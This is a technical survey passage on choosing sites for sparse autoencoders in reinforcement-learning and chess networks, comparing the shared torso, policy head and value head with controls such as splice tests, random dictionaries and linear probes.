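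Nobody knows the right settings for a real agent, so it is better to compare sites across a range of settings. At each site, the researcher trains dictionaries of several widths with different numbers of active features per state, such as 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64, and plots the damage to the network's outputs against the number of active features. If a value-head dictionary preserves the value well with 8 active features and every torso dictionary needs 40 to do the same, the value head represents the value more compactly. If the curves cross, neither site is better overall. A feature that appears at only one sparsity level may be an artefact of that setting.

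Every dictionary should also train until its error has nearly stopped falling. In one of Xiao and Wilson's language-model tests, extending training from 60 to 1,000 passes over the data cut their coordinates' advantage in explained variance from 0.0198 to 0.0016. A difference between sites after a short run could likewise arise because one dictionary trains faster than another. The plots should give the number of features that are ever active, since this can be much smaller than the nominal width. In one dictionary for a Ms. Pac-Man agent, about 80% of the features were dead.

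### The splice test

In a splice test, the researcher replaces an activation with its sparse reconstruction, runs the rest of the network and compares the outputs with the original ones. For the policy, a common measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original probabilities $\pi$ and the new ones $\hat{\pi}$:

$$D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \hat{\pi}) = \sum_a \pi(a|s) \log \frac{\pi(a|s)}{\hat{\pi}(a|s)}$$

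It is zero if the two policies are the same. For the value, the root-mean-square difference between $V$ and $\hat{V}$ is enough. The two numbers should be kept separate, because a good average can hide the loss of one output.

In an invented example, a torso vector has 20 independent components, each equal to $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The policy head chooses between right and left, and the difference between their logits is $2h_1$. The value is $V = 1.5 + 0.25h_{20}$. Three dictionaries make different errors:

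| Dictionary | Variance explained | Policy divergence | Value error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets $h_{20}$ to its mean of 0 | 95% | 0 | 0.25 |
| Sets $h_1$ to its mean of 0 | 95% | 0.33 | 0 |
| Shrinks every component by 22.4% | 95% | 0.012 | 0.056 |

All three leave one twentieth of the variance unexplained. With the first, the critic outputs 1.5 for every state, good or bad, while the policy is still perfect. With the second, the agent chooses actions at random. The third damages both outputs slightly. In a real network, the direction that determines the value could have far less than a twentieth of the variance, because a head can compensate with large weights. A dictionary could then explain 99% of the variance and still lose that direction.

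A PPO agent doesn't use its value output during play, so measuring its score would not reveal the first failure. For an AlphaZero-style program, the researcher can also run the search with the spliced network, since value errors affect which moves the search explores.

A splice error is easier to judge when compared with the error from replacing the activation with its mean, which removes everything the site contributes beyond a constant. In the example, mean replacement gives a value error of 0.25, so the first dictionary preserves none of the variation in value. The evaluation should also break down results by type of state, because a small average divergence can come from a few states in which the agent now walks into an enemy.

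Splicing a dictionary into the value head of an ordinary two-headed network can't change the policy, so the policy divergence is zero even if the dictionary is poor. The torso can be compared with the value head only on value error, and with the policy head only on policy divergence.

Reconstruction errors can also distort experiments on single features. Suppose a researcher uses the first dictionary to remove a feature for $h_1$ and feeds the resulting reconstruction to the heads. The value changes by 0.25 because $h_{20}$ is missing, and the feature seems to have a value effect. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe the remedy, which is to add only the change in the decoded features to the original activation:

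$$x' = x + \sum_i (f_i' - f_i)\, d_i$$

Here $f_i$ and $f_i'$ are the activation strengths before and after the edit. The edit keeps the part that the dictionary failed to reconstruct and leaves the value unchanged, as it should.

### Untrained agents

A dictionary can contain recognisable features even if the network learned nothing in training. A convolutional network with random weights still responds differently to cheese in different places, so an SAE may find a feature for cheese in one corner. The control is to fit the same kind of SAE to an untrained agent with the same architecture. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a comparison of this kind for language models, in which trained and randomly initialised transformers had similar aggregate interpretability scores in several settings.

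In actor-critic agents, an untrained network is a useful control for feature descriptions but not for the splice test. An untrained policy often gives all actions similar probabilities in every state, so even a terrible reconstruction would barely change those probabilities.

### Random dictionaries

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained network and randomised parts of the SAE instead. They trained SAEs on 500 million tokens of activations from the language models Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, including versions in which the decoder directions or the encoder weights were random and could not change. In a milder version, each decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. These are their results for one SAE design in the middle of Gemma, with about 160 active features:

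| Dictionary | Variance explained | Detecting a concept with one feature | Editing one fact without changing others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder near its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Fixed random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Fixed random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

One test measures how well a language model's description of a feature predicts when the feature is active. The fully trained version scored 0.90 and the near-random one 0.88, so a good score on such tests is weak evidence that an SAE has found the directions the network uses.

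Training did help. Across 30 comparisons, the trained dictionaries explained significantly more variance every time, and they were significantly better at detecting concepts in 21 and at editing in 20. The near-random version could also learn more than its name suggests. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of 0.6 to a direction perpendicular to that starting point, since $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. That is far above the cosine of about 0.02 that is typical for two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions. The fixed random decoder is a stricter test, and it did much worse at editing. Korznikov and colleagues call their findings a critique of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict against the method.

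When sites have different sizes, the random control has to be repeated at each one. Among 1,024 random directions in 64 dimensions, the closest to a given target typically has a cosine of about 0.4 with it. In 16,384 dimensions, the best cosine is only about 0.025. A random dictionary therefore comes much closer to any real feature in AlphaZero's layer 20 than in its whole-board layers, so the same score is weaker evidence in layer 20. Comparisons across sites should use how far the trained dictionary's score exceeds the random one's.

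Tests of single features also need a control. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders in a Structured Continuous Model*, which examines a small network that forecasts a stock fund's volatility, proposes comparing the effect of changing a feature with the effect of changing other, randomly chosen features. For an agent, this would show whether a supposed value feature has a larger value effect than an arbitrary feature at the same site.

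### Several seeds

Two SAEs with different random starting weights can learn different features from the same data. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) trained four variants of one SAE design with three seeds each. Only 7 of 34 quality measures separated the variants by more than chance could explain, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several of the other 27, a different variant scored best with each seed. The variants were very similar, so sites as different as a torso and a value head may be easier to separate.

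Evaluation also adds noise. Chanin ran the same tests five times on one fixed SAE. In the test of detecting concepts with a single feature, averaged over 113 datasets, two scores had to differ by 0.004 to be reliably different. Another test removes features for one class and checks whether performance on other classes drops. In one setting, its average score was 0.094, and two scores had to differ by 0.083 to be reliably different.

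Three seeds per setting is a reasonable minimum for comparing sites, and a difference between sites should count only if it clearly exceeds the spread between seeds. The researcher can also match features across seeds by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions and give more weight to those that recur. Recurrence is evidence only that a feature's direction is stable, so its label can still be wrong.

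### Linear probes

If the researcher already knows what to look for, a linear probe may be a better tool. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared the two on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, using activations from the language model Gemma-2-9B. For each task, they chose the best method on validation data and measured it on test data. They did this with a set of five ordinary methods, such as logistic regression, and with a larger set that also included probes trained on SAE features. With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe was chosen from the larger set for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the larger set did slightly worse overall. SAE probes gave no average improvement with few examples, unbalanced classes or wrong labels, and they often generalised worse when the test data differed from the training data.

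Even simpler baselines can outperform SAEs at detecting labels. In all 18 of Xiao and Wilson's comparisons on language models, the best single coordinate of the rotated activations did better than the best SAE feature did on average.

These results are a strong argument against using an SAE to decide whether a site contains a known quantity, such as the distance to the gem. They matter less when nobody knows which quantities to test, because a probe needs labels, while an SAE can suggest features the researcher hadn't thought of. Lamsiyah and colleagues defend SAEs for this kind of exploration, and Kantamneni and colleagues say they can't rule out that SAEs are useful for other tasks. Once an SAE has suggested a feature, though, the researcher can label states for it and train a probe.

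Probes can also help explain why a dictionary lacks a feature. If a probe detects the gem's distance in the value head on held-out episodes but the SAE there has no such feature, the dictionary has failed to capture information that is present at the site. If the probe also fails, the site may lack the information or represent it nonlinearly.

### Board games with a known state

Board games allow a check that most environments don't, because a program can compute the true state of every square. Karvonen and colleagues developed two measures for this in 2024. They defined 768 yes-or-no properties of a chess position, one for each combination of 12 kinds of piece and 64 squares, and another 128 for Othello. They also tested strategic chess features, such as pins.

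The first measure, coverage, is the average over all properties of the best F1 score that any single feature achieves. In the second, board reconstruction, features that indicate a property with at least 95% precision in 1,000 games are used to rebuild the board in 1,000 other games. Suppose a feature is active in 30% of the positions with a white king on g1 and in no other positions. Its precision is 1 and its recall is 0.3, so its F1 score is 0.46 and it contributes little to coverage. It can still help rebuild the board, together with other features that detect the remaining 70%.

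Both measures depend on the properties the researcher lists, as Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge. They used the measures to compare SAEs at one layer of models without a critic, but comparing sites requires more care. AlphaZero's input already contains the board, so a site near the input could score well without any features about good play. A value head might score badly only because it doesn't need to tell every kind of piece apart. A larger dictionary also has more chances to match each property by accident, so this comparison also needs the random control.

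A more recent Othello study partly supports using SAEs. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (*From States to Dynamics*, 2026) tried to detect illegal moves from the activations of a model trained on 20 million random legal games. Their method measures how much the activations change from one turn to the next and needs no labels for illegal moves. It ranked an illegal move above a legal one about 68% of the time using raw activations and about 75% using features from the best of eight SAE designs. Only some of the eight designs improved on the raw activations, and picking the best one probably exaggerates the gain. Linear probes trained on labelled moves also separated legal from illegal moves accurately, so SAEs had an advantage in this study only for detection without labels.

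## Attaching to the shared torso

The shared torso is the only part of the network where a feature can affect both outputs, and one extra forward pass is enough to measure both effects. Both training targets also shape the torso. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that Leela's targets, like AlphaZero's, are the search's visit counts and the game's result.

The torso can also preserve spatial detail that a value head discards. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, describe a chess transformer whose torso outputs a vector $x_i$ for each of the 64 squares. In their largest model for predicting human moves, Maia-3, each vector has 1,024 numbers. The policy head compares pairs of squares, as Leela's does, but the value head begins by averaging all the vectors:

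$$\bar{x} = \frac{1}{64}\sum_{i=1}^{64} x_i$$

The value head averages the torso's output over the 64 squares, which reduces 65,536 numbers to 1,024, and its next layer reduces them to 128. If a researcher adds a direction $d$ on f3 and subtracts it on c6, the average and the value stay the same, but the scores of moves that start or end on those squares can change. A feature active on one square also moves the average 1/64 as much as a feature equally active on all of them. Features for single pieces may therefore have large policy effects and small value effects at the end of a torso whose value head averages over squares.

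### Content that the heads don't use

The main argument against attaching to the torso is that much of its content may affect neither output. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender et al., 2026) provides evidence for this from Maia-2, a network that predicts which move a human chess player with a given rating would choose. Maia-2 resembles an actor-critic agent in having a shared torso, a policy head and a value head, but it isn't one, because it learned from human games rather than from rewards.

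They selected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 predicts a blunder at the lowest rating and the best move at higher ratings. Maia-2 uses the same weights at every rating. Separately, they trained linear probes to detect 172 chess concepts, such as pins and threatened pieces. Average accuracy was about 96% and hardly varied with the rating. The torso appears to represent these concepts about as well when the network plays badly as when it plays well.

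Jiao and colleagues then froze the torso and retrained only the linear policy head. For ratings below 1200, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. The torso already contained enough information for these moves, but the original head hadn't used it. The gain may be inflated, because they trained a separate head for each of 71 concepts and tested it on positions where the best move deals with that concept. For example, a head for threats to e4 could learn to favour moves involving e4. On positions chosen for other concepts, the retrained heads did worse than the original at all but the lowest ratings.

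An SAE fitted to this torso could learn features for many of these concepts whether or not they influence the move. A feature can also matter in some positions and not in others. In a position with 20 legal moves, at most 19 of the 1,024 input dimensions of Maia-2's linear policy head affect the policy, and different dimensions matter in another position. Researchers should therefore measure a torso feature's effects on policy and value over many positions before calling it irrelevant.

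### Dictionaries throughout Leela's torso

Lin and colleagues attached sparse dictionaries to every layer of the torso in Leela's BT4 network. BT4 has 15 layers, numbered 0 to 14, and represents each square with 1,024 numbers. Each layer has a transcoder for its MLP and a sparse counterpart for its attention module, called a Lorsa (low-rank sparse attention). The 30 dictionaries have 16,384 features each, about 490,000 in total, and each allows 30 active features per square.

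An ordinary attention head transfers a whole vector of numbers between squares, whereas a Lorsa feature transfers a single number. Its activation on square $i$ is

$$z_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\,(w_V \cdot x_j)$$

where $A_{ij}$ is the attention weight from square $i$ to square $j$, and the learned vector $w_V$ picks out one quantity. Suppose this quantity is 2 on d3, where a bishop stands, and 0 everywhere else. If the attention weight from h7 to d3 is 0.8, the activation on h7 is 1.6, and all of it comes from d3. A researcher can therefore see where the information came from as well as where it arrived.

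Lin and colleagues trained the dictionaries on 800 million tokens, or 12.5 million full boards, and used another 100 million tokens for analysis. The positions came from human games on Lichess, so the dictionaries may lack features for positions that mainly occur in Leela's own games or its search. Every dictionary explained more than 60% of the variance of its module's output, with lower figures for attention in the middle layers. These figures don't measure how much the policy or value would change in a splice test.

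Three chess players, two rated above 2000 and one above 1000, scored features from 1 to 5 on how consistent their activations were. Transcoder features averaged 4.15, Lorsa features 3.73 and individual MLP neurons 2.05. The players saw the Lorsa features without their source squares, which may have lowered that score. The comparison shows that the features are easier to interpret than neurons, but it includes no random dictionary, and near-random dictionaries can do almost as well as trained ones on some interpretability tests.

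For 21 features, Lin and colleagues also wrote a rule that a program can check. Precision is the share of a feature's active squares that fit the rule, and recall is the share of squares fitting the rule on which the feature is active. These are some of the results:

| Layer | Module | What the feature marks | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | MLP | An opponent's knight | 100% | 100% |
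| 1 | MLP | A square where the opponent's queen threatens mate | 67.0% | 10.0% |
| 6 | MLP | An opponent's piece that a pawn can capture | 97.0% | 86.6% |
| 8 | Attention | A possible check by the opponent's rook or queen | 98.3% | 39.5% |
| 13 | MLP | A square where the player's queen or rook can give check | 64.5% | 75.2% |
| 14 | MLP | The source square of the preferred move | 88.0% | 1.7% |
| 14 | MLP | The target square of the preferred move | 99.2% | 78.7% |
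| 14 | MLP | Every square, if the predicted value is above 0.8 | 89.9% | 41.6% |
| 14 | MLP | Every square, if the predicted value is below $-0.8$ | 83.1% | 77.7% |

Broadly, the early layers detect pieces and the last layer represents the chosen move. The order isn't strict, since layer 1 already has a feature for a mating threat. The 21 features were chosen to illustrate different categories, so they can't show how common each kind of feature is at each depth.

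Low recall often means the description is broader than the feature. The source-square feature is active on only 1.7% of the squares that fit its rule, so it probably responds to a particular kind of move, and other features may cover the rest. The high-value feature is also inactive on most squares in high-value positions. A researcher who used it alone to monitor the critic would miss many positions that the critic rates as nearly won.

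Lin and colleagues did not report how removing the value features changes the value.

### Tracing one move

To find out which features influence a move, Lin and colleagues construct what they call a reasoning pathway. For a chosen move $m$, they remove each active feature $f$ in turn by subtracting its contribution from the residual stream, then measure the change in the move's probability:

$$\mathrm{Eff}(f, m) = P(m \text{ after removing } f) - P(m)$$

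They keep the features with the most influence, 200 in their case study. For each pair of these features in different layers, they remove the earlier one and measure the relative change in the later one. If the change exceeds 10%, they link the two features in the pathway. Reconstruction errors don't distort this kind of edit.

Up to 57,600 features can be active in one position (30 features on each of 64 squares in 30 dictionaries), so a pathway of 200 contains less than 1% of them. The limit of 200 keeps the graph readable, and the features left out may still be relevant.

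In the main case study, White can checkmate by capturing on h7 with the queen (Qxh7+). BT4 solves 99.6% of mate-in-one puzzles without search, but here it gives the mate a probability of only 28.8% and gives a higher probability to a pawn capture on g7.

The mate works partly because White's bishop on d3 protects the queen on h7. Three Lorsa features, in layers 1, 7 and 8, transfer this information from d3 to h7. Blocking the transfer in all three lowered the probability of the mate to 23.4%. Subtracting twice each feature's contribution lowered it to 0.7%, but this edit pushes the activations in the opposite direction instead of only removing the information.

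Another feature marks the squares that the opponent's rook defends. It is active on g7 but not on h7, because a knight on g7 blocks the rook. When Lin and colleagues copied its activation to h7, as if the rook defended that square, the probability of the mate fell to 9.3%. Several later features for queen attacks on h7 dropped to zero.

The most surprising result involves White's own pawn on g2, which has no part in the mate. Removing the pawn from the board and removing its layer-0 feature had almost the same effect:

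| Move | Original position | Without the pawn | Without the pawn feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes h7, mate | 28.8% | 91.7% | 90.6% |
| Pawn takes g7 | 35.8% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| Queen takes d7 | 26.1% | 0.6% | 0.3% |

The match is strong evidence that the feature represents the pawn, but the explanation of why the pawn matters is weaker. Lin and colleagues argue that the pawn makes White's position appear safe, which favours cautious moves, partly through a later feature for queen exchanges. Removing the pawn feature raised the probability of the mate by 62 percentage points and reduced the probability of the queen's capture on d7 almost to zero. Subtracting twice the queen-exchange feature's contribution raised the probability of the mate by only 3.6 points and slightly raised that of the capture. Most of the pawn's effect must therefore pass through something other than the queen-exchange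 feature.

Lin and colleagues also tested whether different moves depend on different features. They took the 100 most influential features for each of the two most probable moves in a position, and measured overlap as the number of features in both lists divided by the number in either. The overlap averaged 7.05%, or about 13 shared features. It was 1.63% in positions where the network strongly preferred one move, 8.39% where the top two were close, and 13.7% where both moves started from the same square. Random features would overlap by 0.17%.

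They conclude that the network evaluates moves largely in parallel. The percentages are less direct evidence for this than they seem, because the probabilities of all moves must sum to 1. If only two moves are plausible, anything that makes one more probable makes the other less so. The two moves would then share few supporting features, regardless of how the network evaluates them. Measuring effects on the scores before the softmax would avoid this problem.

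In 1,000 random positions, features on the chosen move's source and target squares accounted for more of the total effect on that move at deeper layers, and for nearly all of it by layer 14. The design of the policy head mostly explains the value at layer 14, so the gradual rise through earlier layers is more informative. Other pathways include features on the squares of later moves, which is consistent with *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024).

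All these experiments measure effects only on move probabilities, not on the value. A feature that changes only the value would never enter a pathway. In the mate position, the critic might have predicted a win with or without the pawn feature, in which case the feature would have a large effect on the policy and almost none on the value. Recording the value head's output during the same forward passes would have tested this with little extra computation, and would also have shown whether features away from the move's two squares affect the value.

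### Dictionaries for Maia-2 and Maia-3

Some questions need fewer dictionaries. Maia-2's torso ends in two transformer blocks, and Jiao and colleagues fitted one SAE to each. They used the MLP's output, averaged over the block's tokens, before the network adds it to the residual stream. Because the MLP's output is a separate branch, the dictionary may lack information that is already in the residual stream. Maia-2's tokens also come from whole feature maps instead of single squares, so its features can't be assigned to individual squares as Leela's can.

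They tried up to 16,384 features, the size they eventually chose. Low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee recognisable chess features, so they selected the version whose best single features most accurately detected 93 concepts. These were 64 piece locations and 29 properties such as checks and open files. Selecting by known concepts makes sense if the researcher wants to change those concepts, but it could favour the wrong dictionary in a search for unfamiliar ones. In a splice test covering both outputs, replacing the activations with their reconstructions closely preserved the predicted win rates and the chosen moves.

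For each target concept, Jiao and colleagues then took up to 20 of the features that best detected it in the second block and multiplied their activations by between 2 and 20. At ratings below 1200, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 42.7%, compared with 16.3% when randomly chosen features were steered. The features therefore affect the policy, although retraining the head had a much larger effect. They judged the new moves with a chess engine, so the results don't show how the steering changed Maia-2's own value output.

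Monroe and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder with 8,192 features on layers 3 and 4 of an earlier version of Maia-3, which has 8 layers numbered from 0. A feature in layer 3 can contribute to the reconstructed MLP output of both layers, so a computation that spans them may need only one feature. They annotated the first 20 features from each layer, which is a fairer sample than the clearest examples because the order is arbitrary. Most had a recognisable meaning, such as an enemy knight pinned by a bishop or a king in danger of mate on the back rank, but they marked at least six as not interpretable.

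None of the annotations describes the expected result of the game. The sample is too small to rule out value features in these layers, but training may have made them less prominent. Maia-3's value loss has a weight of only 0.1, so the torso probably learned mainly from the policy loss. If a torso dictionary contains few value features, a researcher should check the value loss weight before concluding that the torso is an unsuitable site.

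### Choosing a depth

Later layers can't add information about the state, but they can make it easier to extract. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) fitted linear probes to the input and every torso block, and predicted many human chess concepts more accurately from the internal activations than from the input. They also decomposed each layer's activations into non-negative factors, a forerunner of sparse dictionaries, and found factors related to the choice of move. As they acknowledge, the probes show only correlation, so the layer where a concept is easiest to detect isn't necessarily the one where it affects the output most.

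Researchers often attach SAEs to the middle of the network. Karvonen and colleagues fitted their board-game SAEs after the sixth layer, where linear probes detected board properties accurately. Monroe and colleagues had limited computing power and chose layers 3 and 4, whose features seemed easiest to interpret in early tests. Neither group considered the value output when choosing layers. In BT4, the reported value features are in the last layer, so the middle may be a poor default for studying the critic.

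The best depth can also change while the weights stay the same. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, removed each of Maia-3's 128 attention heads in turn and measured how much a move's score changed. He then averaged the layer numbers, weighting each layer by the total change its heads caused. For example, if heads in layer 2 caused a change of 1 and heads in layer 4 caused a change of 3, the average depth would be $(1 \times 2 + 3 \times 4)/4 = 3.5$.

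Raising the rating input from 700 to 2500 increased the average depth for moves that attack king and queen at once by 0.88 layers for knights and by 0.52 to 0.55 for other pieces. The depth increased even for blunders, which became less probable as the rating rose, so greater confidence in a move doesn't explain the shift. Researchers should therefore compare depths at the same rating or test several ratings, although a shift of less than one layer out of eight wouldn't make a middle-layer dictionary useless. The study covers only attention heads and move scores.

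A practical approach is to fit quick-to-train probes at every depth for both a move-related and a value-related quantity, then train dictionaries at a few promising layers and measure their effects on both the move and the value. The type of site also matters. In Leela's mate position, the information about the bishop arrived on h7 through attention modules in layers 1, 7 and 8, so a dictionary for any one module would describe only part of it. An SAE on the residual stream after layer 8 could represent the combined result as a single feature, but it wouldn't show which layers contributed.

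## Attaching inside the policy head or the value head

Features near the end of a head are easier to connect to the output than features in the torso. If only a linear layer follows, a researcher can calculate each feature's effect directly from the weights. But the head may have discarded or merged information that other parts of the network still use. For example, if an extra pawn and a safer king improve the expected result equally, a value-head dictionary may contain only a feature for "slightly better", and a researcher would need to look at earlier layers to tell which advantage the position has.

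### Calculating effects from the weights

Let $x$ be the last hidden layer of a value head and $V = u \cdot x + c$ its output. If $e$ is the dictionary's reconstruction error, then $x = \hat{x} + e$ and

$$V = (u \cdot b_{dec} + c) + \sum_i f_i\,(u \cdot d_i) + u \cdot e$$

Each feature contributes its activation strength times $u \cdot d_i$, which is the same number in every state. The last term is the part of the value that the dictionary doesn't explain. As an invented example, suppose the corridor agent is on square 1, where the value is 1.31, the constant in brackets is 1, and two features are active:

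| Feature | Activation | Effect per unit | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin one step away | 0.5 | $-0.4$ | $-0.2$ |
| Gem three steps away | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.48 |

The constant and the two features add up to 1.28, so the error term is 0.03. Removing the coin feature would raise the value by 0.2 here and in any other state where its activation is 0.5. In the torso, the same removal could have a different effect in each state because nonlinear layers follow, so the researcher would need an extra forward pass for each feature in each state to measure the effect.

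A linear policy layer likewise gives each feature one constant per action, and only the differences between these constants affect the policy. In other heads, a feature's effect can vary with the rest of the input. Leela's policy head multiplies two vectors, one for each square of a move, so the effect of a feature on one square depends on the vector for the other. Some value heads pass the final sum through a function such as tanh, which keeps the output between $-1$ and 1. A contribution of 0.5 then raises the value from 0 to 0.46 if the rest of the sum is 0, but only from 0.91 to 0.96 if the rest is 1.5.

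### How many dimensions AlphaZero's layers use

Schut and colleagues made the closest comparison of sites, using concept vectors instead of SAEs. A concept vector is a single direction fitted to one concept.

They also recorded each layer's activations on 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games. The rank of these activations is the number of dimensions they span:

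| Site | Total numbers | Rank, AlphaZero games | Rank, human games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 7,616 | 728 | 730 |
| Last torso layer (19) | 16,384 | 8,269 | 7,857 |
| Value head (20) | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| Value head (21) | 256 | 88 | 86 |
| Policy head (23) | 16,384 | 6,771 | 6,544 |

Schut and colleagues informally treat rank as a proxy for the number of concepts, but it is a poor guide to how many features a dictionary would find. With superposition, a layer can have more features than dimensions, so layer 20 could represent far more than 64 features. Rank can also rise without any new information. The input spans only 728 dimensions and layer 19 spans 8,269, although the torso can't contain more information about the position than the input does. A nonlinear layer can raise the rank by computing, for example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-2)$, which turns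 a single distance $x$ into three dimensions. Rank also counts a direction with almost no variation the same as one with a lot.

Layer 23 spans 18% fewer dimensions than layer 19, which is consistent with the policy head discarding some information but doesn't prove it. AlphaZero's games spanned 412 more dimensions than human games in layer 19 and 227 more in layer 23, so Schut and colleagues searched these two layers for concepts unknown to human players. The lack of a difference in layer 20 is weak evidence against the value head, because human games already spanned all 64 of its dimensions and AlphaZero's games couldn't span more.

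### Fitting concept vectors to AlphaZero's search

For a concept with labelled examples, such as the presence of a rook, Schut and colleagues looked for a vector $v$ that scores positions with the concept at least as high as positions without it. The score is $v \cdot z$, where $z$ is the layer's activation. Of the vectors that meet this condition, they sought the one whose entries have the smallest sum of absolute values.

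Their method for dynamic concepts, which concern a sequence of positions, takes its examples from the search. AlphaZero's search settles on one line of play and rejects others. With $z_t^+$ for the activation after $t$ moves of the chosen line and $z_t^-$ for the activation at the same depth of a rejected line, the problem is

$$\min \|v\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^+ \ge v \cdot z_t^- \ \text{ for all } t \le T$$

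Reversing the inequality finds something the chosen line avoids, such as the loss of a piece. The full version also compares the chosen line with rejected lines that branch off later, to exclude vectors that fit a single comparison by chance.

$v = 0$ satisfies these conditions, so a working version needs a margin. Suppose the two scores must differ by at least 1, and $z_t^+ - z_t^-$ is $(2, 0.5)$ after one move and $(1, -0.5)$ after two. The smallest solution is $v = (1, 0)$. This solution ignores the second number, which is higher in the chosen line at one step and lower at the other.

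Schut and colleagues then measured how often the inequalities held on test examples. Besides the piece concepts, they used quantities that the Stockfish program calculates, such as king safety, 14 themes from a set of strategic puzzles, and chess openings:

| Concepts | Torso (19) | Value head (20) | Value head (21) | Policy head (23) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish quantities | 76% | 75% | 73% | 77% |
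| Strategic themes | 92% | 92% | 92% | 90% |
| Individual openings | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% |

A random direction would satisfy about half of the inequalities. For the strategic themes, the differences between layers are well within the standard errors of 6 to 9 points. For the Stockfish quantities, the largest gap is 4 points, between layer 21 and the policy head. Each score has a standard error of 2 points, so the gap is only weak evidence of a real difference. These results show no sign that either head discards whole categories of chess knowledge.

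However, the strategic scores may be weak evidence about the particular themes. A line counted as rejected only if its estimated value was at least 0.2 lower than the chosen line's and it had fewer visits. A direction that tracks the expected result could therefore satisfy many of the inequalities for every theme, and a value head should certainly contain such a direction. Testing each theme's vector on the other themes' puzzles would show how specific it is.

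The scores for individual Stockfish quantities are also erratic. One endgame-weighted measure of material balance scored 80% in the torso but only 30% in layer 21, which is worse than chance. A value head that did not use material would be very surprising, so the vector probably failed to generalise.

With only a few training examples, the policy head did slightly worse than the other layers on strategic themes, whereas the value head did worse on pieces. Schut and colleagues suggest that strategic themes may matter more for the value than for the policy, but the difference is too small to establish this.

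### Amplifying a concept and teaching it

A direction can separate positions without affecting the output. To test for an effect, Schut and colleagues replaced the activation $z$ by

$$\tilde{z} = (1-\alpha)\,z + \alpha\beta\,\frac{\|z\|}{\|v\|}\,v$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the size of the change. They used the strategic puzzles, with 100 positions per theme, and counted how often the network's most probable move was a correct solution. They edited layers 18 and 19 in the torso and layer 23 in the policy head. Amplifying a theme's vector could raise the share of correct moves, and vectors that had scored well on test examples helped most.

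The best value of $\beta$ was 0.01. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the edit halves the original activation and adds a vector only 1% as long as what remains. Adding a vector this short could change the top move mainly where two moves were already close. At layer 23, in a tuning run on two themes, the score was 59.4 with $\beta = 0.01$ and fell to 40.3 with $\beta = 2$. The weaker results for poor vectors are a partial control, but random directions of the same length would be a better one. The experiment didn't edit the value head or measure the value output.

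The same study also tested whether a concept could help another network. For each vector from layer 19 or 23, Schut and colleagues collected positions that exemplified the concept. As the student, they used an earlier checkpoint of AlphaZero that chose the same top move as the final version in less than 20% of these positions. They trained it to match the final version's policy on some of the positions and tested it on the rest, where it agreed with the final version more often than a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The students also improved on random positions, but less. In the examples shown, 50 passes over a small set of positions brought a student to a level that would have taken 10,000 to 100,000 passes in self-play.

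This step eliminated 97.6% of the candidate vectors, and a novelty test removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving fewer than 2 in 100. Four grandmasters later studied puzzles based on the remaining concepts. The share of AlphaZero's moves they found rose by 6 to 42 percentage points, but they were tested on different puzzles before and after studying, and there was no control group.

Both the amplification and the teaching test favor concepts that affect moves. A concept that improved only the student's value estimates would fail the teaching test, because the student learned from the final version's policy and the score counted matching moves. A researcher could adapt the test to the value head by training the student on the final version's value estimates and measuring its value error on new positions.

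### A dictionary at the end of a Q-network

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning Models*, DuPlessie fitted a dictionary directly before the outputs of a Q-network that plays the video game Ms. Pac-Man. The network estimates the expected return of each of nine joystick positions, and the agent usually picks the position with the highest estimate. It has no separate actor and critic, so the same nine estimates are used both to choose actions and to evaluate them.

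After training the network on 20,000 games, DuPlessie recorded the activations of its 512-unit last hidden layer during another 20,000 games. The top-k SAE had 2,048 features, of which 50 could be active at a time. About 80% were never active in a test on 1,000 games. With 50 features active per frame, the remaining 410 or so were each active in about 12% of frames on average. DuPlessie considers features active in more than 10% of frames unlikely to be interpretable, so the dead features probably made the live ones harder to interpret, although some live features were still below that threshold.

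Feature 55, for example, is active in 1.05% of frames, when the player is moving left along the bottom of the screen. It raises the estimates for going up and for continuing left, and lowers those for turning back. Only a linear layer follows, so these effects are proportional to the feature's activation.

Feature 1410 is active in 2.39% of frames, while the player is losing the last life. It favours moving up and to the right, but the game ignores the joystick then. DuPlessie concludes that the network learned this concept even though it brought no benefit in training. The feature has no benefit for choosing actions, but a Q-network also has to estimate returns accurately. After the last life, the future return is zero whatever the agent does, so a feature that lowers the estimates for all nine actions could reduce the training error.

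Averaging can separate the two roles. If a feature changes the nine estimates by $q_1, \dots, q_9$, the average change $\bar{q}$ is similar to a value effect, and the differences $q_a - \bar{q}$ determine which action the feature favours. A feature that lowers every estimate by about 3, with small differences between actions, would mainly be a value feature. The reported effects of feature 1410 show only which actions it favours, so its average effect is unknown. The death animation also looks different from ordinary play, so an SAE might find a similar feature in an untrained network.

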